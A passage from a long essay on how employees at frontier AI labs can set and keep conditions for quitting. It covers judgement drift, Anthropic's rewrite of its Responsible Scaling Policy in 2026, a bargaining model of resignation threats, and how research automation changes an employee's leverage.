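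All these tasks are very different from a career decision. The participants were often students, with a few minutes to decide and little money at stake. In the cheating experiments they could also tell which answer was dishonest, but people at a frontier lab may sincerely disagree about whether a release is wrong. Drift could be stronger at work, where it can build up over years and objecting can damage friendships. However, an employee also has time to think and can ask for advice. Fischer and Gollwitzer assume that people usually plan whistleblowing rather than do it on the spot, whereas Bocchiaro's students had to decide almost immediately.

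### Drift inside organisations

Case histories resemble the real decision more closely, though they cannot isolate causes. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, wrote about his former colleagues in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Many of them doubted the war but kept quiet to protect their "effectiveness", the standing that made senior people listen to them. An official who fought too hard over one decision might have no say in the next, and the same reasoning applied when the next one came. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap, and thought it also kept people from resigning in protest.

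Even open disagreement could become part of the routine. George Ball, the under secretary of state, regularly argued against escalating the war. In Thomson's account, this let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and let the others feel they had given the opposing view a fair hearing, while the escalation continued. Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

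Unlike the employee in the numerical example, these officials noticed what was happening, but they kept saving their influence for a better moment. A red line could have helped by specifying in advance an issue on which they would use that influence. Still, Thomson was one insider looking back on a policy he thought disastrous, and we can't learn from his essay how often officials who keep quiet go on to win a more important argument.

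In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people's sense of what was normal changed in the years before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. All seven people on board died. Engineers had designed the booster rockets so that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals in their joints. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they found damage to a seal. They studied it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and did the same when later flights came back with more damage. Each conclusion became the starting point for the next review. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not think they were doing anything wrong.

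The Challenger engineers thought they were learning, because each flight that returned safely gave them more data on how much damage a seal could survive. The original design allowed no damage at all, and someone who reread it could have pointed that out. But Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster. Engineers also relax standards that really were too strict, and few people write books about the cases where that goes well.

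### The case for changing your mind

After three years at a company, an employee has probably read internal test results, watched its leaders make difficult decisions, and seen which of their own early fears came true. It would be strange for them to be bound by a rule they wrote before they knew any of this.

Past opinions in AI safety partly support this objection. In one online discussion, a researcher said that people in the field often hold strong and rather arbitrary views about what would be terrible to do. He thought it was probably good that Anthropic had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the world would probably be worse off if its staff had resisted more. If he is right, an employee who had made this a red line would have left over something beneficial. He also thought that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligent in predicting whether they would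 advance the frontier. An employee could therefore have a fairly good reason to trust the leaders' predictions less, even if the effect on AI progress was a bad reason to leave.

Joe Carlsmith considered this problem in his essay on joining Anthropic in 2025. He accepted that people absorb the views of those around them and that the company might be an echo chamber. He took some comfort in having published his main views on AI before joining, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. But he would not commit to "learning nothing that moves my worldview closer to that of other staff". He did not think he had strong enough reason, at that point, to mistrust his future conclusions. If he came to believe that working there was a mistake, he hoped he would simply admit it and leave.

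Outsiders can compare Carlsmith's later views with those he has already published. He wrote that the technology had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. If he says in 2028 that the chance is 1 percent, readers can ask him what changed. His aspiration to leave protects less against drift, because it depends on a conclusion he would reach after years inside the company. If the company had gradually won him over for bad reasons, he would probably conclude that joining had been right.

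Even so, his refusal to bind himself seems reasonable for beliefs. Someone who promised never to agree more with their colleagues would have to ignore good arguments. A red line about conduct, such as executives lying to the board, does not require ignoring good arguments.

### Telling learning from drift

An employee cannot be sure from introspection what is influencing their decisions. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, another Anthropic employee said that owning company shares had almost no effect on their decisions. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed this was a risk, and thought their social environment, their stable high-status job and the appeal of being in the know were much stronger pressures than the shares.

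Before taking the job, a recruit can check whether she expects anything other than evidence to change her view of the company. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company does more good than harm, and expects that two years inside will either raise this to 80 percent or lower it to 40 percent, with equal probability. Her possible later views average 60 percent, as they should if she expects only evidence to change her mind. But if she looks at people who joined before her and predicts that she will end up at 80 percent whatever she finds, then either she already has reason to believe 80 percent, or she expects something other than evidence to change her mind.

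A staff member who looks for signs of drift in her colleagues should also talk to people who left. If 100 people join and the 50 who are disappointed leave, the remaining 50 will all think well of the company even if nobody's judgement has drifted. Agreement among long-serving staff is therefore weaker evidence that the company is doing well than it appears.

She can also write down what would change her mind. For example, she might decide to worry less about AI systems sabotaging the company's research if outside testers planted 100 acts of sabotage and the company caught at least 95. She would probably learn something from such a result. She may also learn something from finding that the people who run the monitoring are thoughtful and kind, but if she relaxes for that reason, she would need to explain why it was enough, given what she wrote earlier.

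A staff member who is considering relaxing her quitting condition can also check whether informed people with nothing to gain have moved in the same direction, and whether all her changes of mind have made it easier to stay. Neither would prove much alone, because outsiders may lack the confidential evidence that persuaded her, and she may have started out too pessimistic. But if she cannot name the evidence that changed her mind, and nobody outside finds her reasons convincing, she should probably keep to the original condition.

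### Lines that the company can move

A written limit offers little protection if the people it restrains can set it aside. By 1985, NASA had imposed a formal launch constraint because of a problem with the shuttle's seals, so a flight could go ahead only if someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA had waived the constraint six times in a row before the fatal flight, and that the senior officials responsible for that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

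Giving a friend a say in any exception helps with a private condition. It doesn't help when the condition is tied to the company's current safety framework, because the company can amend the framework. In the earlier example, suppose the framework sets the limit at 10 and the company raises it to 14 after the fifth step. An employee who relies on the current framework then has no reason to object until the eighth step, when the risk reaches 16.

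The employee could instead treat any loosening of the framework as a reason to leave. But some early limits will have been wrong, so they might resign over a sensible correction. To avoid that, they would have to judge whether the company had learned something or had drifted. They would have to make that judgment while the company was explaining why the change was reasonable, as Anthropic's staff had to when it rewrote the RSP.

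## What happened when Anthropic rewrote the policy that an employee's red line named?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep acceptable. The year before, Zac Hatfield-Dodds had said he would quit over a severe or wilful violation of the policy containing this promise. He did not think the change met his condition, and readers asked him why not.

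### What Hatfield-Dodds had committed to

Hatfield-Dodds joined Anthropic in 2021. He mentioned his written conditions in a 2025 reply to an essay that accused the company's early staff of speeding up AI. He had written some of them before he joined and others when Anthropic introduced the RSP and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

He shared four red lines: the one about the RSP, one about the abolition of the Trust, and two soft ones, about Anthropic's effect on the world and its leaders' integrity.

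He cared about the Trust because the law gives Anthropic's board a lot of discretion in weighing profit against the public good. He trusted the current leaders, but wanted something binding to stop the balance from shifting towards shareholders as the money grew and new people took over. He argued that the Trust provided real oversight because trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it. His critic wanted much more, such as full-time trustees and a safety researcher who reported to them and whom Anthropic could not fire.

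### What version 3 changed

The policy in force before the rewrite was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. The company called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 security had to stop most criminals from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and ASL-4 security had to stop states from doing so.

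Anthropic also said that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would look for interim measures that were just as good. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would pause the training of any comparable or stronger model until the security was in place.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund compared the texts for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and showed how this exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.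 The second version widened it to any rival that passed a threshold without similar protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards moved into the second group. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in that group on its own.

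| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot make a model safe enough | Restrict the model and pause training of comparable ones | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| AI can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risks are acceptable | No threshold at this level |
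| Security against theft by states | Required for the most dangerous abilities | Recommended for the industry |
| What the Trust receives | Reports before Anthropic goes ahead | Risk Reports promptly after executives approve them; a veto if comparison with rivals plays a major role |

The second row concerns the ability that Anthropic asked 16 of its staff about in its Claude Opus 4.6 survey, only weeks before it removed the threshold.

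Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also added a roadmap of public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months. Williams and Freund say Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. They say it now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it is well ahead.

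Version 2.2's rules applied to its own replacement. They required the board to approve the change and consult the Trust, but gave the trustees no veto. Anthropic's changelog doesn't record what the trustees advised.

Version 3.0 gave the Trust's trustees a veto in cases where Anthropic argues that a risk is tolerable because rivals are already imposing it. But it no longer promises them a report before ordinary releases. Hatfield-Dodds had cited those advance reports as one example of real oversight. Neither change met his condition about the Trust, which only covered its abolition.

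### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave his own, more detailed reasons. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach the abilities that required protection against states. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. He cited a RAND report that found the top level of security was not currently possible, though version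 2.2 required at least the level below that, not the top level itself.

Karnofsky also thought that pausing alone would probably achieve little, because of what he called the "grey zone", a potentially long period when a company can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company that stopped then would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

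His third reason was that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement about its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, so people felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions. Employees with quitting conditions face much the same pressure.

One commenter was astonished that people had written such long replies without mentioning Karnofsky's financial stake in Anthropic. But Williams and Freund, who do not work there, ended up agreeing with much of his case. They first reacted badly to the loss of the pause promise. On reflection, they thought it better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not honor, partly because they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They still thought the change made Anthropic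 more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Is rewriting a policy a way of violating it?

The reader who first challenged Hatfield-Dodds accepted that Anthropic had followed its procedure for making changes, but did not see why that should matter if the company was always going to change the policy once it became too burdensome. The reader also asked for an example of what would count as a violation if version 3 was not one, even in spirit. The example had to be something short of Anthropic becoming bad for the world overall, because Hatfield-Dodds already had a separate condition for that.

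Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions", and listed five things that would be violations:

- going ahead because rivals' models are just as risky, without the approval of the board and the Trust
- breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead
- knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report
- hiding too much of a Risk Report from outside reviewers
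- retaliating against someone who reports a breach

This answers part of the challenge. A company could do any of these things and still be good for the world on balance, so the condition covers cases that his broader ones might miss. Most of the items involve deceiving people or bypassing the board, which an employee can reasonably consider worse than openly changing a rule.

However, four of the five items are about provisions that Anthropic introduced or substantially rewrote in version 3. Only the rule against retaliation was already there in much the same form. A list written in 2025 would have started with training or releasing a dangerous model without the required safeguards, and that item is now gone. If Anthropic removed its promise to delay when it is in the lead, breaking that promise would drop off the list too. So the condition protects against a company ignoring its current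 rules but does almost nothing if the company loosens them.

Hatfield-Dodds also rejected the claim that cost was the reason. He objected to version 2 because he thought following it would not have led to good outcomes, and he considered version 3 the better policy for the world as it had turned out. Governments had done less about catastrophic risk than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments.

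Both descriptions seem partly right. Karnofsky himself cites both the damage to the company and the small public benefit as reasons, and he thinks safety policies should get as much risk reduction as they can per unit of "business pain". Someone can believe both that keeping a promise would have hurt the company and that it would have done little good, but people are more easily persuaded that a promise does little good when keeping it would hurt the company.

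More importantly, whether version 3 is better has to be judged under the soft conditions. Hatfield-Dodds accepted this, and said that an update he thought bad might well lead him to conclude that Anthropic was bad for the world or that its leaders lacked integrity. That position is coherent, but it means that when the RSP changed, the condition that mentioned the RSP played no part in the decision, which depended entirely on the judgement of someone who had worked at the company for about five years.

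### Had Anthropic misled the public?

Another reader addressed the second half of the condition, about misleading the public. The reader guessed that most people had understood the RSP to mean "we won't do this" rather than "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". The reader argued that Anthropic had either broken an implied promise to keep its commitments or failed to correct a misunderstanding that it could easily have corrected. The reader asked Hatfield-Dodds to accept that his condition had been met or explain which step of the argument was wrong.

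Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to change the policy, including its promise, and did not limit the reasons. But Anthropic had also described one situation in which it might lower its safeguards, and by its own account that situation had not yet arisen. Someone who had read the whole document, including the footnotes, could still have expected the promise to last until a rival passed a threshold. Karnofsky considered waiting until then but decided against it, mainly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and because dropping the promise at the last moment would have taught other companies that such commitments can be abandoned as soon as they are inconvenient.

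There is better evidence that people were misled. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Karnofsky agreed that it had been easy to get this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Williams and Freund found that the company had failed to correct that impression.

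Whether this met the condition depends on whether "severe or willful" also applies to misleading the public, a question a reader had raised in 2025. If it doesn't, there was a serious argument that the condition had been met, which Hatfield-Dodds needed to answer. Otherwise, someone would have to show that Anthropic meant to mislead or that the harm was severe. The same reader had said in 2025 that Anthropic had somewhat willfully left a convenient misconception about the RSP uncorrected, but did not consider this severe.

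Hatfield-Dodds had already written that he would read concrete suggestions for improving the policy and argue internally for any he agreed with, but that he was unlikely to find public engagement a good use of his time. That is understandable, since employees don't owe strangers a continuing defence of their careers, but it means he has not publicly answered the strongest objection to his interpretation.

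### Which wordings would have been met?

Other versions of the same condition would have given different results.

| "I will resign if Anthropic..." | Met by version 3? |
|---|---|
| seriously violates its RSP | No, if only the current text counts |
| does anything that version 2.2 would have forbidden | Not by the rewrite itself, but by the first later act that broke the old text |
| withdraws its promise to hold back models that it cannot make safe enough | Yes, on 24 February 2026 |
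| weakens the RSP in any way | Yes, but an earlier version would already have met it |

An employee who planned to leave over any weakening of the policy would probably have left by October 2024, when Anthropic released version 2.0. That version raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. In May 2025, it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason for each change that a sensible person could accept, and resigning over the testing schedule would have been an overreaction.

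Such an employee would also have had to read four more revisions of the policy, which Anthropic made between April and July 2026. For most of the recent versions, Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every change, which a friend outside the company could check in an evening. It lists no such copy for version 3.0, so the friend would have had to compare two long documents with different structures.

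Naming version 2.2 in the red line would have closed the loophole, but it would also have tied the red line to that version's paperwork rules. Version 2.2 required a report on each model that Anthropic tested fully, and the company now covers several models in one Risk Report, so an employee might have had to resign because a report had the wrong title.

A red line that names the specific promise works best here. The small revisions would not have triggered it, but the large one would have, on a definite date and based on a public document. Whether the employee should then have resigned depends on how much they had relied on the promise. Suppose one person took the job because they thought there was a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe. The rewrite removes most of what that person was relying on, so resigning makes sense. A colleague who had always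 put the chance at 5 percent, and who joined to do research that needs the strongest models, has lost very little. Resigning over a more honest document would probably be a mistake for that colleague, and the same wording would work better as a yellow line.

Another option is to tie the condition to a text the company cannot edit, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that under the code, a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But developers use their own frameworks to decide what is acceptable, so the condition would still partly depend on the company's policy.

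### Drift or sound judgement?

Few other Anthropic employees seem to have said publicly what the change meant for their decision to stay. Karnofsky was enthusiastic about the new policy and had no reason to leave over it. Other defenders of the change argued about whether the old policy had ever been unconditional and whether the new one would help bring in regulation.

One critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the old promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. He had mostly seen one quotation from Evan Hubinger, who said critics had mischaracterised it. People who did rely on the promise may have left quietly or decided that complaining wasn't worth it.

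The checks for telling learning from drift give mixed results. Hatfield-Dodds could name what had changed his view of the policy, and most of it was public, including weak government action and competitors' minimal commitments. Williams and Freund, who had less to gain, moved in a similar direction. But Hatfield-Dodds's conclusion let him keep his job, and many well-informed outsiders did not share it. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

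A single public case cannot settle whether this was drift or sound judgement, because Hatfield-Dodds could have written the same thing whether or not his standards had slipped. He has kept his full list private, so outsiders do not know whether it includes a more precise condition about pausing. They also do not know what he told his colleagues while they were drafting version 3.

Karnofsky's response would be easier to judge if he had written down in 2025 what he would do if Anthropic gave up the promise to pause. The possibility was easy to foresee, because the policy included a rule for changing it and critics had long pointed out that Anthropic could use that rule. He has since mentioned a private document about the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and says he may write a public version. If he publishes it before any of those circumstances arise, readers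 can compare what he does with what he wrote.

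## How does a threat to leave give an employee leverage?

A quitting condition can influence a company's decision only if managers expect that the decision would lead someone they want to keep to quit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's published condition probably put little pressure on Anthropic when it rewrote the RSP, because he did not think the rewrite met the condition. A clearer condition might have put more pressure on the company, depending on whether managers believed he would leave and how much they wanted to keep him.

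### Complaining and leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is the classic account of how leaving (exit) and arguing for change (voice) interact. Hirschman wrote in *Exit and voice* (2008) that the two are not mutually exclusive. Voice carries more weight when the listener knows that the speaker could leave. A manager who wants to keep a researcher has a reason to take her objections seriously, even if she never mentions resigning. If he is sure she will stay whatever happens, he can more easily disregard them.

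An employee loses this influence once she leaves. A researcher who has resigned can still criticise the company in public, but she no longer goes to its meetings or reads its test results, and she can no longer threaten to leave. Hirschman thought that easy departures could even protect a bad organisation. Nigeria's state railway stayed inefficient because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks and the railway could rely on public money. A lab with eager investors might likewise face less pressure to change after its most worried staff leave.

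Drawing on James Thomson's essay about Vietnam, Hirschman argued that a dissenter gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest, when everyone expects him to object and then stay on the team.

He also saw that nobody can fully escape a harm that reaches everyone. A researcher who resigns because she fears her company's AI still lives in the world it affects, so she has a reason to care whether threatening to leave would do more good than leaving.

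### Making the threat believable

Carrying out a threat to resign hurts the employee too. Once the company has crossed her red line, resigning may not undo the damage, and she may prefer to keep her job. A manager who foresees this will ignore the threat.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) explained how people can get round this problem by giving up their freedom to back down. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

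Few employees could arrange such a bet, but they can stake their reputation. Schelling pointed out that this works only if other people know both what someone promised and what they did afterwards. A researcher who tells only her manager about her condition for quitting risks little by staying. If she has published it, and outsiders can see that the company has crossed her line, staying will make her look unreliable.

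*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) groups ways to make a commitment credible into reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. An employee could reduce her freedom of action by giving a friend a resignation statement to publish if the company crosses her red line. She could change her payoffs by publishing her quitting condition in advance. She could manipulate risk by, for example, interviewing elsewhere as the company approaches the line, which would make her departure more likely but not certain.

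The theory came from reasoning and experience rather than experiments. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it used constantly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. But he admitted in the 1956 essay that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately.

### A small model

Five quantities are enough to model when a threat to resign should work. All five are in the same units, so either side could convert them into money.

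- V is what the company gains by crossing the line.
- L is what it loses if the employee leaves.
- c is what leaving costs the employee.
- s is what staying after the breach costs her in conscience.
- r is what staying costs her in reputation, if she made the condition public.

After a breach, the employee leaves if s + r > c. If the company expects her to leave and cannot pay her to stay, it avoids the breach when L > V.

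Suppose V = 100, L = 400, c = 20 and s = 10. The company would gain 100 from the breach but lose 400 if she left. But if she has made no public promise, she loses 10 by staying and 20 by leaving, so she stays. Because the company knows this, it crosses the line.

Now suppose she publishes her quitting condition, and would lose 15 in reputation by breaking her word. She would then lose 25 by staying, so she would leave. The company would gain 100 but lose 400 if it went ahead, so it holds back.

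This result no longer holds if the company can offer her money. She prefers leaving to staying by only 5, so a retention payment of slightly more than 5 keeps her. The company crosses the line, pays her and still gains almost 95.

| The employee's position | Staying costs her | Payment that would keep her | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public promise | 10 | None | Crosses the line |
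| Public promise, r = 15, payment impossible | 25 | – | Holds back |
| Public promise, r = 15, payment possible | 25 | Just above 5 | Pays her and crosses the line |
| Public promise, r = 120, payment possible | 130 | Just above 110 | Holds back |

To keep her, the company has to pay her at least s + r − c, the amount by which staying is worse for her than leaving. If it can pay her to stay, the company holds back only when both L and s + r − c are greater than V. With these numbers, r would have to be more than 110, over seven times the amount needed to make the threat believable.

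Negotiating harder would get the employee more money but would not protect her red line. Before a breach, any payment between 25 and 100 leaves both her and the company better off than if the company doesn't cross the line, but the people the line was meant to protect are not part of the deal. If she refused to accept a breach for less than 60, for example, the company would agree to pay that because it would still gain 40.

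An employee's threat to leave can be credible even if leaving would hurt her more than the company. Slantchev's notes reject the common belief that a credible threat must hurt its target more than the person making it. Suppose that after a breach she would lose 500 by leaving and 700 by staying, so the company would have to pay her more than 200 to keep her. If the breach would gain the company 100 and her departure would lose it 400, the company would hold back, because both the payment and the loss are larger than the gain.

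### Why a promise not to count money matters

Hatfield-Dodds has promised not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay. In the model, a promise like this can have more effect than a small increase in r. Suppose the employee would lose 20 by leaving, of which 15 is pay and shares and 5 is interesting work. If she ignores money, she weighs 10 for leaving against 5 for staying, so she leaves even if she has published nothing, and no retention payment would change her decision.

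Managers may doubt that she would turn the money down, but a moderate chance that she would is enough to deter them. When r is 15, a payment of about 5 would normally keep her. If there is a chance q that no payment would keep her, the company's expected gain from crossing the line is 100 − 400q − 5(1 − q), which is negative once q is above 24 percent. By comparison, raising r from 15 to 25 only raises the price of keeping her from 5 to 15.

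An employee could make her promise to leave more convincing by saying publicly that she would disclose any retention offer, or by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit a large sum if she stayed. Schelling warned that the other side can sometimes pay the third party to release someone from such a contract. Signing similar contracts with several people would make this harder.

A company could also offer her something other than money, such as more computing power for her safety team or an invitation to the meetings where executives decide on releases. Accepting might be right if the concession would prevent more harm than the breach would cause. But the officials Thomson described also stayed to keep their influence, so she would do well to decide beforehand which concessions could justify staying.

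The company can also try to lower r. Schelling described how a negotiator may undo an opponent's commitment by arguing that it does not apply, or by confusing the audience about what keeping it requires. Vague words like "severe" in a quitting condition make this easier. If managers persuade most people that the breach was a technicality, the damage to her reputation might fall from 15 to 5. Her total loss from staying would then be 15, less than her loss from leaving, and the company would not have to give anything up.

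### When the company is unsure

Managers rarely know how much an employee cares about her job or her conscience, so they have to estimate p, the chance that she will leave, and compare pL with V. With L = 400 and V = 100, they should hold back if p is above 25 percent, again assuming that they cannot pay her to stay.

Suppose they think she would lose anywhere from 0 to 50 by leaving, with every value equally likely. If her conscience is her only reason to leave (s = 10), they will put p at 20 percent and expect to lose 80, so they cross the line. If she also has 15 in reputation at stake, p rises to 50 percent and the expected loss to 200, so they hold back. Uncertainty also makes her more expensive to buy off. To be sure of keeping her, they would have to pay 25, enough to keep someone who would lose nothing by leaving. That is five times the earlier payment but only a quarter of what the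 company gains.

Threats that she does not carry out reduce p, the chance that managers think she will leave after an apparent breach. Suppose managers initially see a 50 percent chance that she keeps such promises. A promise-keeper would leave after 80 percent of apparent breaches and honestly judge that the rest were not breaches. Anyone else would leave after 5 percent of them. Managers then put p at 42.5 percent and expect to lose 170.

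The company crosses her line anyway, because it has more to gain than usual, and she stays. The chance that she is a promise-keeper falls to about 17 percent, and p for the next breach falls to about 18 percent. The expected loss is now 72, which is too little to prevent a breach worth 100. She may have had good reasons to stay, but managers who cannot see them will take her next threat less seriously.

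Organisations often have a stronger incentive than individuals to carry out threats. Schelling gave the example of an insurance company, which can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver because it needs its reputation intact for later accident claims. An employee can resign from a job only once, so carrying out the threat does nothing for her future bargaining with that employer. She may still care whether people elsewhere in the field trust her word.

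### What if the company acts first?

Some managers would be glad to see a critic go. If a researcher often finds reasons to delay releases, her departure might save the company trouble, which would make L negative. Her threat would then give managers an extra reason to cross the line.

Even if the company values her, telling it about her condition gives it time to prepare. Suppose her sudden departure would cost the company 400, but six months spent training a successor would reduce this to 60. The company could then dismiss her or move her to another project, cross the line, and still gain 40 overall. Dismissing her would be less attractive if she had announced her condition publicly, because it might cause a scandal. She could avoid some of the risk by mentioning the condition before she accepts the job. A company that objects can then decline to hire her before she has given up anything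 to work there.

A threat can also come too late. Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to carry out the act, or at least commit to it, before the other side could make the threat. If a company has already promised a model to customers, holding it back may mean losing their contracts as well as the gain from the release. If that raises the cost of holding back from 100 to 450, a certain loss of 400 from her resignation would no longer stop the release. She would resign, the company would release the model, and both would be worse off than if she had made her threat before the company signed the contracts.

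### Who would the company miss?

The loss L includes the work an employee would have done, the delay to other people's projects, the cost of finding a replacement, and any colleagues or customers who follow her out. It can vary widely between two people with the same job title. If a senior researcher is the only person who can fix a failing training run, L might be 400 if she is gone for a month. For an engineer whose colleagues can take over her work, L might be 30. The engineer cannot prevent a breach worth 100 to the company by threatening to leave, even if managers are certain she would go.

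This is why Alex Turner's plan at Google relied on one senior scientist. Four such engineers could also cost the company at least 120 if they could agree to leave together.

Safety staff may have a low L even if they are excellent at their jobs, because their work often prevents harm to people outside the company and may bring in no revenue. A company that cared only about profit might save money if a team studying long-term risks left, at least until something went wrong. This is a problem for the idea of joining a lab to gain influence, since the people most willing to threaten to leave may be those the company would miss least.

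There are exceptions. A company may have only a few people who can run the dangerous-capability tests it needs before a release, and their departure could delay a valuable product. Research on making models follow instructions reliably can also improve the product. A safety researcher who resigns publicly may worry recruits, customers and lawmakers more than a departing engineer would. To estimate her own L, an employee could start by asking what work would stop, and for how long, if she did not come to work next month.

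### Does automated research weaken the threat?

A company can more easily do without an employee if AI can do her work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

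*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. So someone who mostly watches training runs has probably lost more leverage than someone who writes inference code.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and respondents may have pictured losing their least useful colleagues, but the answer suggests that many teams could spare a typical member more easily than their agents. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, as The Rundown AI reported. Claude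 leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

However, automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release systems. Agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement.

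This could raise L. Suppose ten researchers each run one project and spend 80 percent of their time on routine work. If agents take over all of that work, each researcher can direct five projects. Losing one person would then stop five projects instead of one, unless a colleague could take them over.

But that assumes the company has enough computing power for all 50 projects. If it can run only 20, the nine remaining researchers can direct all of them with time to spare, so one departure barely slows the research. OpenAI's September report also says that computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. When computing power is the main limit, a researcher keeps her leverage only if she chooses projects better than her colleagues do.

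OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a company can also redirect its resources quickly when one line of work stalls. After OpenAI imposed extra security restrictions on its Astra model, the computing power used for one kind of training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of that fall. The other work may have been less valuable, so OpenAI may have recovered less than 85 percent of what it lost. But someone estimating L should still subtract whatever the company could achieve by moving people and computers to its next-best project.

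Judgement may not stay scarce for long. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers' advantage in ideas would last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do safety research.

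If automation reduced a researcher's L from 400 to 90, even a guaranteed resignation would no longer prevent a breach worth 100. A researcher who wants to influence her company should therefore re-estimate her L each year and favour triggers that are likely to occur while the company still needs her. A condition meant only to protect her own judgement can work just as well after the company has stopped needing her.

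## What happened when Google staff tried to hold the company to a weapons pledge?

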